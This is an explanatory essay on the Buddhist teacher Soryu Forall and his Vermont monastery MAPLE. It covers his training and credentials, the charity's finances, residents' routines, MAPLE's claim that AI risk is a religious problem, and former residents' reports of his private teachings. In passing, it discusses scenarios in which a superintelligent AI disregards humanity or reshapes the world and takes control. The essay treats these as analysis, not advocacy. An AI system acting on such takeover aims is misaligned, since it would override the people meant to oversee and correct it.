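# Soryu Forall and MAPLE: contemplative training as a response to AI risk

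## Who Soryu Forall is and what MAPLE does

Soryu Forall is an American Buddhist teacher. He founded and is head teacher of the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a residential training centre in rural northern Vermont. He and MAPLE hold that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous because the people and cultures shaping it are not wise, and that people can develop wisdom through training. They therefore see a monastery as a sensible place to work on AI. They expect long meditation, ethical discipline and a demanding teacher to change what a person wants and how clearly they see, and they think people changed in this way would build different machines or know when to stop building them.

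Concern about existential risk from AI began outside Buddhism. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are often cited as possible causes. AI is considered another because a system far more capable than people, with different aims, might be impossible to stop. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers or humanity intend, and most people who work on it treat it as a technical problem of how engineers train and test the systems. Much of the early discussion took place in the rationalist community, a network around the internet forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and notice their own biases. MAPLE has drawn both residents and critics from that community.

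### Forall's training

Forall grew up in South Burlington, Vermont, as Teal Scott, a name that still appears on MAPLE's tax returns. When the Vermont newspaper Seven Days profiled him in 2012, he was 36 and said he had gone "from being a child to being an adult in monasteries". He had left Williams College after a year to go to Japan at 18, and later went back to finish a degree in economics. He told the paper he had wanted a place where he could ask questions full time and where people would expect him to find answers, and that he had not been looking for a religion.

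He trained for several years in Japan under Shodo Harada, a Rinzai Zen master whose students work on koans, which are short, baffling questions or stories that ordinary problem-solving can't resolve. He became a monk at Harada's monastery. The Secular Buddhist Association's *Episode 227 :: Soryu Forall :: Center for Mindful Learning*, an interview with him, lists three monasteries that came next, which were one of the Ambedkar movement in southern India, a Tibetan Kagyu one in the far north of the country, and one in eastern China belonging to Ch'an, the Chinese tradition from which Zen descends. William & Mary's *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a page on the college's website about American Buddhism, dates his ordination to 1998 and adds that he served as head monk at the monastery in southern India. The notes to a podcast episode, *Soryu Forall*, give the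 total length of his intensive monastic training as a decade.

These accounts agree, but they probably all come from a biography that Forall or MAPLE supplied, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Even so, one of his sharpest critics, a former resident, accepts that he spent more than ten years in Asian monasteries.

The stay in India matters because MAPLE names Ambedkar Buddhism and Rinzai Zen as its two main inspirations, according to William & Mary. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into the lowest Hindu caste, founded his movement as a way out of caste and reinterpreted nirvana as a society free of poverty and discrimination. The pairing is unusual, but MAPLE's argument about AI depends on both the sudden shift in a single mind that Rinzai Zen teaches and the social reform that Ambedkar sought.

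After Asia, Forall returned to Vermont and began with a project unrelated to AI. He founded the Center for Mindful Learning, which spent two years and $200,000 developing software that led schoolchildren through short mindfulness exercises. Seven Days reported that at Smilie Memorial Elementary School, a small school that used the software every day, office referrals for bad behaviour fell from 78 over six months in 2010 to 13 over the same months of 2012. The drop could have many causes, since the figures cover one school and have no comparison group. Forall was optimistic about technology at the time. He said people had designed it to be what it is, and "we can design it to be something better".

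Two collaborations gave Forall standing outside Vermont. Shinzen Young, an American meditation teacher known for a secular, systematic method of mindfulness, worked with him for years. Forall helped Young develop and teach his methods, and Young lectured at MAPLE. According to a former resident, Young also helped found MAPLE and ordained most of the people who took lay ordination there, a formal commitment that stops short of becoming a monk, but the formal affiliation has since ended. The other collaborator is Chade-Meng Tan, an early Google engineer who became a bestselling author on mindfulness. *Buddhism for All* (Tan and Forall, 2023) sets out the essentials of Buddhism from its earliest texts, and the pair's publicity page for the book includes a personal blessing from the Dalai Lama. That blessing does not certify Tan or Forall as a teacher, for which Zen has a separate procedure.

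### Ordination and transmission

Zen teachers traditionally base their authority on a lineage. When a master judges that a student has understood, the master recognises the student as an heir, which is called dharma transmission. The heir can then recognise others, and the chain is supposed to run back to the Buddha, though the first thousand years or so are largely legend and the later links are much better recorded.

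Ordination comes before full transmission. It marks a commitment to the tradition and doesn't require any particular depth of insight. In Sōtō, the other large Japanese school, a student first takes sixteen precepts and receives a small robe and a new name. A student who wants to be a priest then goes through a second ceremony. *Shihō*, or inheriting the dharma, comes later and is what people usually mean by full transmission. Rinzai has similar stages but ends with *inka*, a master's seal of approval after long work on koans. Few Rinzai monks receive *inka*, so it isn't strange for a monk to lack it, though it is stranger for the head of a monastery.

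Forall is ordained. In online discussions of MAPLE, people who know Zen from the inside have said that, to the best of their knowledge, he does not have transmission, meaning that no senior teacher has named him as an heir. They conclude that his authority is charismatic in the sociological sense, meaning that he leads because people are willing to follow him. One of them believes he received some limited permission to teach, of uncertain extent. That commenter had been put off getting involved because there would be no other teacher's judgement to rely on if things at MAPLE seemed to be going wrong.

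One reader of that exchange asked whether the word "ordained" in Forall's biography was a lie. Another commenter answered that it was neither a lie nor misleading, because ordination in Zen has a low threshold and the biography claims nothing more. That seems right. The Secular Buddhist Association and William & Mary both write "ordained", and neither credits him with transmission. The commenter who raised the matter accepts that Forall probably doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but thinks he has at times presented his credentials in a way that would confuse people outside Zen. The reader who asked the question had taken ordination and transmission to mean the same thing.

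It is less clear how much Forall's lack of transmission matters. Teachers with full transmission have done plenty of harm, and no one certified the Buddha. But MAPLE's central proposal is that wisdom can be trained, so it needs some way to tell who has it. Zen uses transmission, which is fallible but at least relies on someone else's judgment. At MAPLE, Forall assesses his students' progress, but there is no public evidence that a master in his own lineage has made an equivalent assessment of him.

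### The organisation and its money

MAPLE's age depends on which event is counted as its start. A William & Mary page gives both 2008, the year Forall came home, and 2011. The Seven Days profile dates the founding of the Center for Mindful Learning to about 2010. That is still the charity's legal name, though it does business as the Monastic Academy. Suozzo, in *Vermont Nonprofit Navigator*, dates its tax-exempt status to September 2011. Residential training came last. In its press release *The Monastic Academy Hosts Visitor Weekends for Meditation & Leadership Training Program* (2016), the charity described the programme as a little over three years old, so it must have begun around 2013.

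The academy was then in Johnson, Vermont. Residents committed to at least a year and paid a one-time fee of $6,000, with aid for those who could not afford it. They received room, board and a monthly stipend. In the same release, the Center for Mindful Learning announced that it had raised over $1.5 million for a second centre near San Francisco, for entrepreneurs and startups. Siviq's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, a tabulation of the charity's tax returns, lists much smaller sums: revenue of $279,760 for 2016 and total assets of $288,253 at the end of that year. The $1.5 million presumably included pledges or money that someone else was holding.

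A year later the charity had assets of $1.58 million, and its debts had risen from $101 to $1.14 million. It seems to have bought property on credit, which fits the move to the present 123-acre site in Lowell, further north. MAPLE has also had branches in California (Oak) and Canada (Willow), in a network called CEDAR. When Willow began, MAPLE's *Willow Three Month Intensive* invited five people to take part in "a three month experiment in neo-monastic system design".

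Lowell has never been large. A former resident counted about thirty people living there in 2020. William & Mary counted nineteen plus Forall, and the *MAPLE* entry in Global Ecovillage Network's directory of intentional communities lists 25.

Gifts provide most of MAPLE's income. Siviq reports that in 2024 the charity took in $843,892, including $746,897 in contributions, and spent $593,405. Its revenue had peaked at $1.1 million in 2020. American charities must calculate how much of their support comes from large donors, counting only the part of each donor's gifts above two per cent of total support. For MAPLE, that threshold was about $76,000 over the five years to 2024. It received $3.76 million in gifts in that period, and $2.23 million of this was above the threshold, so well over half came from people or organisations that each gave more than about $76,000. Cause IQ's *Monastic Academy*,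 a profile based on the 2022 return, lists one large institutional grant of $295,000 for general support from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies.

MAPLE labels very little of its spending as AI work. Its 2024 return lists $6,853 for an "AI project", compared with $36,833 for the kitchen and food. This understates the effort if the training is itself AI work, as MAPLE believes, but the amount is too small for a technical research programme of any real size.

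MAPLE's entry in the Global Ecovillage Network directory lists it under "Single Leader or Founding Couple", the category for communities in which one person or partnership has ultimate authority. On paper, MAPLE also has a board. Siviq lists five voting members in 2024, four of them as independent, with Forall as both president and chair. On an American tax return, independence mostly concerns pay and business dealings, so a devoted student can qualify. A former resident has since described a board of three, made up of Forall and two of his former students. MAPLE reported a conflict-of-interest policy but no audited accounts and no independent review of executive pay. Forall's pay is a modest $40,000. Some former residents have made serious allegations about how he uses his authority, while others credit the training with changing their lives.

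### A month at MAPLE

MAPLE's stewards train full-time while keeping the place running. According to its page for prospective stewards, they follow a "Responsibility schedule" on most days and usually have one retreat week a month, so a typical month has three working weeks and one week of silence.

Developmental Spaces' *Monastic Academy* reproduces MAPLE's own description of a working day, which starts with chanting and meditation at 4:40 in the morning. An hour of exercise and a silent breakfast follow, then work for the charity or intensive practice until lunch, then chores and a few free hours. Another block of work or practice comes later, and the day ends with meditation from seven and chanting until about nine. The schedule runs six days a week, all year, and William & Mary lists twenty days of annual holiday. Stewards mostly cook, clean, chop wood and clear trails. They may also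 help raise money, including from their own friends and families, which MAPLE presents as part of leadership training.

During the retreat week, work mostly stops. Residents keep silence and meditate for most of the day, and Forall or another teacher gives a long talk in the evening. Each person has a short private interview about their practice roughly once a day. Some residents also spend one to three months alone in a cabin. The teacher sets each student's meditation. MAPLE also uses two newer methods alongside the Buddhist practice. Circling is a group exercise in which people say aloud what they notice happening between them, and the Bio-Emotive Framework is a technique for working through emotions.

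In a programme description reprinted by Cause IQ, the charity says the training is meant to take students through three stages. They first grow enough to find their own power, then undergo a "transpersonal shift" in which they give it up, and then learn to hold it ethically. The second stage, which is the hardest for an outsider to check, sets the monastery apart from the many leadership courses that offer the other two.

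MAPLE also offers less intensive ways to take part. William & Mary describes a coworking residency, whose guests meditate twice a day and otherwise work at their own jobs, and an AI residency for people building AI systems meant to benefit humanity, which lasts at least a month and costs $1,500 to $2,500 a month. Participants in the six-week online course, MAPLE Fundamentals, meditate for half an hour a day. MAPLE's *Monastic Academy Launches Mobile Monastery National Tour* announced a 2026 touring version of the monastery, with stops in Boston and Montreal.

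### How MAPLE came to the rationalists

The first quality MAPLE lists for a steward is "You care deeply about the existential risks facing life on earth". It also looks for a record of achievement that has left the applicant unsatisfied, at least one week-long retreat, and "a desperation to achieve awakening". It is wary of people in fragile health and of people who would be uncomfortable under a revered teacher. In the 2010s, the rationalists included many young, capable people who were already deeply worried about the end of the world. Many of them lived around San Francisco Bay, where MAPLE had been planning a second centre since 2016 and where Oak later opened.

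The charity's wording also shifted from justice and the environment towards existential risk, and by 2022 it was offering training to AI safety researchers. MAPLE and Oak also applied for grants from effective altruist funders. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and it overlaps heavily with the rationalists.

People sometimes exaggerate how much movement there has been between the rationalist community and MAPLE. The usual example is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking. One critic wrote that its people and MAPLE's overlapped significantly. A former CFAR employee who had trained at MAPLE replied that only two CFAR employees had ever done so, both after leaving their jobs, though some of the many people who had attended CFAR's workshops had also trained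 there. The same person thought the two worldviews were very different. Rationalists and MAPLE's residents could agree that AI might end the world but on little else, least of all on whether meditation was a way to find out what to do about it. Other former CFAR staff had objected early on to how MAPLE marketed itself to rationalists, particularly its claims to be an effective charity and to be really helping to save the world.

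## What Forall and MAPLE have said about AI

MAPLE trained leaders for years before it offered to do anything about AI. Its present aims are far more ambitious, and some are much better documented than others. Forall has explained part of his view in public talks and interviews, and MAPLE has published more on its website, in quarterly reports and in programme notices. The most startling claims about AI come from former residents, who have described what he taught them in private.

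### From finding a vow to preventing extinction

One of Forall's early public statements is his interview on the podcast Buddhist Geeks, *Awakening Is the End of All Feedback Loops* (2015). He was then running what the podcast called a "modern monastery" for people who wanted to combine awakening with responsibility. Awakening, in Buddhism, means seeing through the habits of mind that cause suffering, and Forall tied it closely to personal discipline. The feedback loops in the title are probably those habits, since the podcast's notes link to an explanation of *sanskara*, an Indian term for the traces that past actions leave in the mind, which prompt new actions. The podcast's summary doesn't mention AI.

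MAPLE's publicity was about leadership. In an undated profile on the publishing site Issuu, it promised to combine "ancient monastic practices with modern leadership skills". William & Mary quotes a Q&A page in which MAPLE compared its work culture to a startup's and told residents they might spend one day on a marketing campaign and the next on a new teaching programme. At that time MAPLE did not fully align itself with Buddhism and cared more about questioning assumptions than spiritual beliefs. It now describes its task as making a new religion.

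In Voices with Vervaeke's *The Monastic Academy w/ Seishin*, a MAPLE teacher explained that residents were supposed to train for a week, a few months or some years and then go back out to serve the world. She mentioned three centres, and the Canadian one was only starting in 2020, so this was still the public account around then or later. A former resident remembers MAPLE presenting itself as a "vow accelerator", where people came to find a vow, meaning a commitment that gives direction to a whole life, and to become mature enough to keep it.

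By then Forall was also telling audiences that modern life was destroying the living world. In October 2020 he spoke at Oak, MAPLE's Californian branch, to five young professionals, most of them new to meditation. In a recording that a former resident has made available, he tells them they are "part of the machine that's destroying life on earth" and that the mind they have lived by "is not trustworthy". MAPLE uses the word "trustworthy" elsewhere too. According to William & Mary, MAPLE's network of centres, CEDAR, aimed at a more trustworthy global culture, and MAPLE later applied the word to machines. On its undated page for prospective stewards, MAPLE similarly asks for people willing to transform their lives to fit "the truths of our current era".

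The former resident reports that in early 2022 Shinzen Young, who had helped found MAPLE, asked Forall to speak less often to trainees about social collapse and climate and nuclear catastrophe. By the same account, Forall responded by attacking Young's worldview in front of the community, calling it materialist and humanist.

Most people who work on existential risk worry about losing humanity's future. Forall and his students talk about all life, and they think its destruction has been going on for centuries. On this view, AI is the latest stage of that destruction. "The environment is already destroyed," wrote Joshua Meyers (2026), a mathematician training at MAPLE, in *Taking a break from math to do monastic training*, an online discussion with other mathematicians. He cited a report that wild mammals now make up only 4 per cent of all mammals by weight.

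### The turn to AI

The former resident says the change of direction came in spring 2023, when Forall announced that MAPLE would concentrate on AI. MAPLE had already been offering training to AI safety researchers, but the former resident remembers the change as a sudden decision that Forall made alone.

The public record is consistent with that date. In *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending*, a profile for The Atlantic, Lowrey (2023) wrote that "a number of important researchers" think the views of a monk in remote Vermont on AI matter.

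Lowrey opens with Forall in the meditation hall, giving about two dozen residents a history of humanity. He says people began to communicate in stories seventy thousand years ago, and some began to get beyond stories twenty-five centuries ago, when the Buddha lived. He dates the start of the "utter decimation of life on this planet" to the scientific and industrial revolutions three hundred years ago. Now, he says, the "crazy suicide wizards" of Silicon Valley have created AI, and he sees "no reason" to think it will preserve humanity, "as if we're really special".

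Much of this resembles Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, which also starts from the cognitive revolution and counts humanism as a religion. But Forall also told the residents that the destruction of life has followed "the same curve" as the growth of human intelligence, and that both are exponential. If he is right, a machine that increases intelligence again should increase the destruction too.

The curve is weaker evidence than it sounds. Population, energy use and farmland also grew steeply over those three centuries, and any of them might explain the loss of wildlife at least as well. People have also used their intelligence to notice the loss and, in some places, to reverse it. Forall has a stronger case when he denies that humanity is special. People wiped out many species because they wanted the land, not because they hated them, and a far more capable AI system might treat people the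 same way. But AI safety researchers reached that conclusion without drawing on Buddhism.

In August 2023 the French weekly Courrier international reprinted the profile as *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* ("the monk who is waiting for an AI god"). Its summary describes Forall's aim as an "enlightened AI" and calls this more than a whim, because many experts listen to him and attend retreats at his monastery. Lowrey had given much the same reason for taking him seriously. The experts' attendance is good evidence that he has an audience in the field, but poor evidence that the audience accepts his account of AI, since researchers go on retreat for many reasons.

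Forall discussed that account at length in an undated podcast, The Integral Stage's *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1 "Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom" w/ Soryu Forall*. According to the host's summary, he sees a fanatical religion of data-ism emerging, whose followers feel compelled to summon a digital superintelligence, or deity, whatever the consequences. Data-ism, a word that Harari helped to popularise, means treating data processing as the highest good. Forall is trying to explain a puzzle: why the heads of several AI companies keep building a technology that they warn could end humanity. But competition could also explain it, since a company that expects a rival to build the system anyway may race ahead without any religious motive.

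MAPLE's most practical response has been its AI residency. Besides the terms already described, William & Mary says that AI residents must join the morning and evening meditation and chanting, and that they can get mentoring from people with doctorates in AI, sometimes for a fee. In its directory entry for the academy, Developmental Spaces says the aim is to build "trustworthy systems for human and artificial intelligence", so people and machines have to meet the same standard. This makes sense if, as Forall told his listeners at Oak, modern minds are untrustworthy, because a machine they build will probably share their faults. For people, MAPLE mostly uses the *Daśabhūmika Sūtra*, a Mahayana Buddhist text that describes ten stages on the way to becoming a buddha. It is hard to see how anyone would apply those stages to a machine.

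The public statements became more ambitious over the next few years. In September 2024 MAPLE posted *AI & The State of the World*, a talk in which Forall starts from "the danger that our mind poses to life on Earth". In January 2025 the Monastic Academy's online series *Buddhism for AI* began with a 49-minute episode on what AI is. The notes to *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, an undated interview with Simonsen, describe MAPLE as developing the wisdom, compassion and power needed "to create AI systems that genuinely care for all life". An earlier online essay, *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, summed up the thesis as an attempt to produce saints who could grasp existential risk. A monastery might plausibly produce a few saints, but creating AI systems is a different kind of work, and MAPLE's budget for it is tiny.

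Religion has since become the centre of the message. MAPLE's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, reads "Building a religion for AI". MAPLE has also called itself "a Buddhist collective that is replacing the global suicide cult destroying life on Earth". In 2026, someone who returns each year to train there reported that MAPLE now teaches that the AI problem is entirely religious, and that the solution therefore is too.

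### Why MAPLE calls the problem religious

MAPLE uses the word "religion" very broadly. Humanism, as Forall seems to mean it, is the view that human beings and their wishes matter most. Materialism is the view that only physical things are real. Neither has a god, but together they offer an account of what exists and what to live for, which seems to be enough for him to count them as religions. The former resident recalls frequent lectures against both, and against transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits. Forall reportedly said that one of MAPLE's main purposes was to remove such "evil" ideologies from residents' minds and replace them with a trustworthy one.

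This definition is so broad that any disagreement about what machines should be for would count as religious, so the AI problem is bound to count too. MAPLE still has to show that Buddhism is a better answer to it than the alternatives.

Its case begins with facts and values, which many Western scientists and philosophers keep apart. On their view, an engineer can find out what a system does, but whether that is good is a separate question. The classic argument comes from David Hume, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how things ought to be.

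A MAPLE resident who defended the monastery online rejected this separation, writing that truth and goodness are entangled but that "intelligence" on its own has never realised it. The resident had met serious mathematicians who had promising ideas about AI alignment but were confused about what is good. Mathematics could not help them, because people can express wholesome and unwholesome things in it equally well. The resident saw the same weakness in better theories of society, which are also a technology that people can use either way. MAPLE therefore wants to settle what is good first and then help people put the answer into mathematics.

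The trainee who returns each year makes a related point about intention. Forall's first words to this person were "The mop is too dry", and it was only pushing the dirt around. The trainee came to think that intention shapes every action, even doing a calculation or running a system that works the same way for everyone, because choosing to use the system already expresses an intention, which the user may not have noticed. That seems true, and it is a good reason to distrust engineers who call their tools neutral. But it doesn't show that facts depend on values, since the mop was too dry regardless of what anyone intended.

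Many AI safety researchers would agree that intelligence alone doesn't find the good. They usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But people often believe this because they separate facts from values, which MAPLE refuses to do. If truth and goodness are entangled, a mind that learned enough truths ought to find goodness too, and a superintelligence would be safer than Forall thinks.

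MAPLE can escape this only if people find goodness through something other than intelligence, and Forall appears to think they do. In the 2020 talk at Oak he called thinking in concepts "delusional" and said that no model anyone holds is true. On this view, meditation reveals what models leave out. That makes the argument consistent, but it rests on a claim about what meditators perceive, which someone who hasn't had the experience has no obvious way to check.

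Meyers applies this to his own field, category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the relations between them. He thinks it could give science and engineering new foundations that support the biosphere. If people did this badly, the result could be worse than what exists now, so he is training his mind first. He calls Buddhism "the stem cell of ideology" because it can become whatever ideology the circumstances require. He concedes that all ideology is make-believe, but says the harm comes from being addicted to it. In his view, the best ideologies are not very addictive and help people give up their other addictions, and Buddhism meets both criteria.

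V Slicer, another member of the forum, asked why anyone should look for the best ideology to spread instead of changing social relations directly. Slicer argued that most people's circumstances rule out monastic life and that Buddhist institutions have sometimes adapted to an unjust order. Slicer's example was Uchiyama Gudō, a Sōtō Zen priest who criticised Buddhist leaders for saying that karma justified low social position. His school stripped him of his priesthood and restored it only in 1993, long after his death. Meyers replied that ideology and social relations have to change together, but that the change should start with ideology, where people can choose freely.

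This does not really address Gudō's expulsion. The men who expelled him belonged to a tradition that had trained minds for centuries, and the school later admitted that it had aligned itself with the establishment around the emperor. If training made people see clearly, these men should have been among the first to notice this.

### The cyborgregore and artificial wisdom

Forall uses "cyborgregore" for a collective mind that AI systems form. He adapted the word from "egregore", a term in Western occultism for a group mind, or an idea that acts through the people who hold it. "Egregore" is useful for describing nations and companies, which can seem to pursue aims that none of their members chose. The "cyborg" part of Forall's word suggests that people who rely on AI systems also belong to the collective mind. One commenter who has described MAPLE's strategy uses "cyborgs" for people who have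 built AI into most of their work, and expects MAPLE to offer them its religion one day.

Many people could accept a modest version of this idea. Huge numbers of copies of a few models now answer questions from people and from one another, and together they may behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing one copy. Calling the result a mind is a much stronger claim. Economists, for example, can study how a market coordinates millions of people without supposing that the market has experiences.

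Forall proposes artificial wisdom as a remedy. The summary on The Integral Stage describes this as a system that would "temper, balance, and constructively direct AI". In other words, a wise AI would guide other AIs.

It is much less clear how anyone would build one. MAPLE's public code gives a few hints. One of its fifteen collections on GitHub supports a guide to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Another is a copy of a program for running Llama, Meta's language model, in less memory. MAPLE can't have made the copy before February 2023, when Llama came out. The collections also include an experiment with Tiny Tapeout, which lets amateurs have small chip designs manufactured, and a component for something that MAPLE spells "Cyborgregor". Judging by its name, the component handles text in small chunks, which programmers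 often do so that a language model can look up relevant passages. So MAPLE has evidently tried to build something called a cyborgregore using ordinary tools, but the descriptions don't indicate how these tools would make a model wise.

The idea is also hard to reconcile with what Forall says about wisdom. If thinking in concepts is delusional, a language model seems unlikely to be wise, because it learns from what people have put into words. He could reply that people would supply the wisdom and the machine would only spread it. In that case the system would be as wise as the people who trained it, and MAPLE would have to show that its residents are wise enough.

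### What Forall reportedly teaches in private

The former resident, who trained at MAPLE from May 2020 to September 2023 and now considers it a high-control group, describes a much stranger doctrine. Forall reportedly said he entered samadhi, a deep state of concentration, and used it to read the cyborgregore's mind, as spiritual masters supposedly read other people's minds. He also reportedly told the community that AI systems are "definitely suffering", and teaches that MAPLE alone can cultivate the collective mind needed to create a cyborg guru for all the other cyborgregores. Some residents took this to mean turning Forall's own mind into a kind of AI god.

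The reported political aims include founding the next world religion, leading a world government with its own military and opening 500 monasteries within fifty years. MAPLE would also develop a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery".

About half of the former resident's quotations come from recordings or published writings, and the rest are from memory. The former resident was living at MAPLE when Forall announced the plan for a superintelligence, but says the secret doctrine about cyborgregores developed later, so must have learned at least part of it from other people.

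MAPLE's published material makes the claims about religion and MAPLE's unique role easier to believe. MAPLE says openly that it is making a religion for AI. In its summer 2025 quarterly report, as quoted by the former resident, Forall wrote that global problems can be solved only by organisations whose ideology lets people grieve fully enough for the "global mind" to realise wisdom, and that there might be "just one organization" like that. His interviews and MAPLE's programme pages contain no similar support for the claims about psychic contact, suffering machines and a world government with an army.

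MAPLE's defenders have mostly answered its critics in general terms. One current resident wrote that "cult" is a word people use to discredit every alternative to the existing system, and another attributed hostile reports to self-sabotage by young people with problems. Neither reply addresses what Forall did or did not say about AI.

The version MAPLE is working towards matters a good deal. People could still ignore a wise system that only advised and restrained other AIs, but they might not be able to leave if a superintelligence turned the whole world into a monastery.

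## Could wiser people reduce AI risk? The argument and its critics

MAPLE could be right to train people even if nobody ever builds a wise machine. The argument for the training is a theory of change, meaning a chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants:

1. A bias in the human mind keeps the AI race going.
2. Rational argument does not remove that bias.
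3. Monastic training does, at least in some people.
4. Those people, or a religion they design, change what people with power over AI do.

Trinley Goldenberg (2026) makes most of the positive case in *The Case for MAPLE*, defending the claims about the bias, the limits of rationality and the value of monastic training. Goldenberg has lived at MAPLE for more than five years and was Head of Operations for part of that time. Herschel, who lived there from 2019 to 2021 and later worked for it remotely, explained in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* how saints might help with AI, but does not believe they will. In the discussion under that post, a former AI fellow at MAPLE described how a new religion might help.

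The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each has an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen. That wouldn't be a bad bet with so much at stake, and one MAPLE resident also wrote that the chances are "slim and dim".

### The bias that argument leaves in place

Goldenberg came to MAPLE by way of the rationalists. A root cause analysis of existential risk had convinced Goldenberg that the mind is one of the causes, and the rationalists, whom Goldenberg met through a CFAR workshop, seemed to have found something important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to the community, had written years earlier about how cognitive biases distort people's judgement of global risks. But Goldenberg came to think that rationality, as Yudkowsky and later CFAR taught it, was not enough. In Goldenberg's view, a "fundamental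 bias" perpetuates existential risk, and most people who work on the risk ignore that bias.

An ordinary cognitive bias is an error of judgement that people can sometimes correct for once they learn about it. Buddhism traditionally looks for a deeper problem in craving and in the belief in a separate self that craving serves. A person might follow every step of an argument that a project is dangerous and still want to be the one who completes it. This would help explain what puzzles Herschel, who thinks the AI race will most likely end in human extinction, that no one wants this, and that no one seems able to choose otherwise.

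Competition could also explain part of this, without any special bias. It gives a company a reason to keep going once it is in the race, but it doesn't explain why so many people who feared the technology founded companies to build it.

CFAR's record is also weak support for Goldenberg's argument. Several people who were involved with CFAR have said they were disappointed with what its methods achieved. Goldenberg concludes that the training has to go deeper. One could equally conclude that it is hard to improve people's minds on purpose, and that a monastery attempting something more ambitious should expect to do worse. Herschel thinks the rationalists are largely doing their job already.

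The general idea that the moral outlook of AI builders matters has better support. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has no stake in MAPLE. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. Utilitarians want to produce as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. He writes that some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

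His argument supports the first step of MAPLE's case but weakens the case later. The people he worries about have compassion for every being that can feel, as a Buddhist saint does. Forall denies that humanity is special, and MAPLE wants AI systems that care for all life, so a very well-trained student might decide that human survival is not what matters most. A Buddhist could reply that the first precept forbids killing and that nobody may replace existing beings with happier ones. This reply is good, but it relies on a rule, and MAPLE's case for training was that people need something better than rules and arguments.

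### Can monasteries produce saints?

Goldenberg thinks the remedy is spiritual attainment within a monastic tradition, especially a Buddhist one, and that the present age needs a new monastery for its own problems, including AI. Herschel argues from history that monasticism probably does something, because people have independently invented it at least three times, with robes, chanting and vows of poverty. He says it produces a small number of saints, by which he means people whose virtue is obvious even to those from other traditions and distant cultures. But the existing traditions are conservative and premodern, and their saints do not think about extinction from AI, so MAPLE is trying to produce saints who do.

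One commenter objected that people who greatly inspire others have almost never started out in a school meant to make them inspiring. Herschel answered that many religious leaders trained in ordinary religious institutions, and that musicians get extensive coaching in every part of performance. History has examples on both sides. Teresa of Ávila and Thich Nhat Hanh both entered religious communities young, while Gandhi never trained in a monastery. Herschel's answer shows that religious training can precede sainthood, but not how often monasteries succeed. Success is also harder to judge in a monastery than in a conservatoire, where an audience can hear whether students play well.

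Another commenter was much harsher, arguing that repeated invention of an institution shows only that it can sustain itself, and that people have also reinvented extortion and oppression hundreds of times. The commenter added that religion might even create the appearance of saints, because it shapes both the monks and a culture's ideas about virtue. Herschel's point about foreign observers partly answers this, since a sceptical outsider does not share those ideas. But outsiders mostly hear about monks whose reputations have travelled, and those monks are the most likely to appeal to them.

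Herschel's own doubts are about MAPLE in particular. Herschel thinks it has produced too few people who are even slightly saintly, and that its advanced students are too "lopsided" to train others.

### How would saints change anything?

The commenter who doubted schools for inspiration pointed out that even if MAPLE produced a dozen saints who cared about AI, they would not be famous, powerful or particularly skilled, so it isn't obvious what they would do next. Herschel listed three possibilities. They might use their wisdom to solve the technical problem of alignment, which Herschel finds "mostly just silly". They might join the technology industry and purify its culture from within, which seems a little more plausible but still unlikely. Or they might "somehow" resolve the incentives behind the AI race, at home and internationally.

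All three require knowledge as well as virtue. Herschel thinks people at MAPLE, probably except for one AI researcher, do not understand what AI is, or perhaps even the incentives that drive it, well enough to act usefully in research or politics. MAPLE's AI residency could help if it brings in people who already have the knowledge, since it would be easier to give good engineers more courage than to teach monks engineering.

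MAPLE often cites the Quakers, whose religious convictions helped to end slavery. Herschel is sceptical and suspects that economic incentives mattered more than religious conviction in movements like this. He adds that most religious revivals of the last two centuries produced little beyond a few decades of devotion among their members. Even if the Quakers deserve most of the credit, change was slow. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and Britain did not abolish its slave trade until 1807, 119 years later. The Quakers also relied heavily on petitions, pamphlets and alliances with people who had no intention of becoming Quakers. MAPLE could copy those methods, but if its view of the danger is correct, it doesn't have as much time as the Quakers did.

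The former AI fellow's version avoids some of these problems, because the saints need not become powerful. In this account, MAPLE is designing an ideology strong enough to spread among people who already have power. MAPLE is still at the design stage and isn't trying to grow, but it will later offer the result to the "cyborgs", or heavy users of AI. The fellow expects these people to become far more competent than everyone else, but also more isolated and confused. Chatbots will seem to understand them better than their friends do, and older sources of meaning will stop working for them. They will then look for a new religion, and their kindness will matter to everyone because they will hold so much of the power. Shared beliefs also let large groups cooperate, which might help companies in a race that none of them feels able to leave.

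This is a clever account of who might convert and why. The fellow says it applies if AI gradually takes over what people now do and decide, rather than improving in a sudden explosion. But a gradual transition would also leave time for laws, treaties and technical research, so there would be less need for a small group to train as if the world depended on them. If the transition were sudden, the religion would probably arrive too late.

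The people Forall hopes to convert would also have to find it convincing. One critic who watched a couple of his videos was shocked to hear him say that secular humanism rules the world and makes no sense, without showing any curiosity about why people believe it. Herschel, who is more sympathetic, agreed that Forall is poor at describing secular humanism, and suggested that he was trying to evoke the feeling behind it more than its explicit arguments. That may work on a retreat, but it is a bad way to approach engineers, who will notice at once that he hasn't described what they think.

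### A lab leader who comes back wiser

A hypothetical case makes the hardest part of the chain easier to see. The head of a leading AI company spends three months at a monastery and comes home no longer interested in money, fame or being first. She now wants only to avoid a catastrophe, but her company's one serious rival is still racing.

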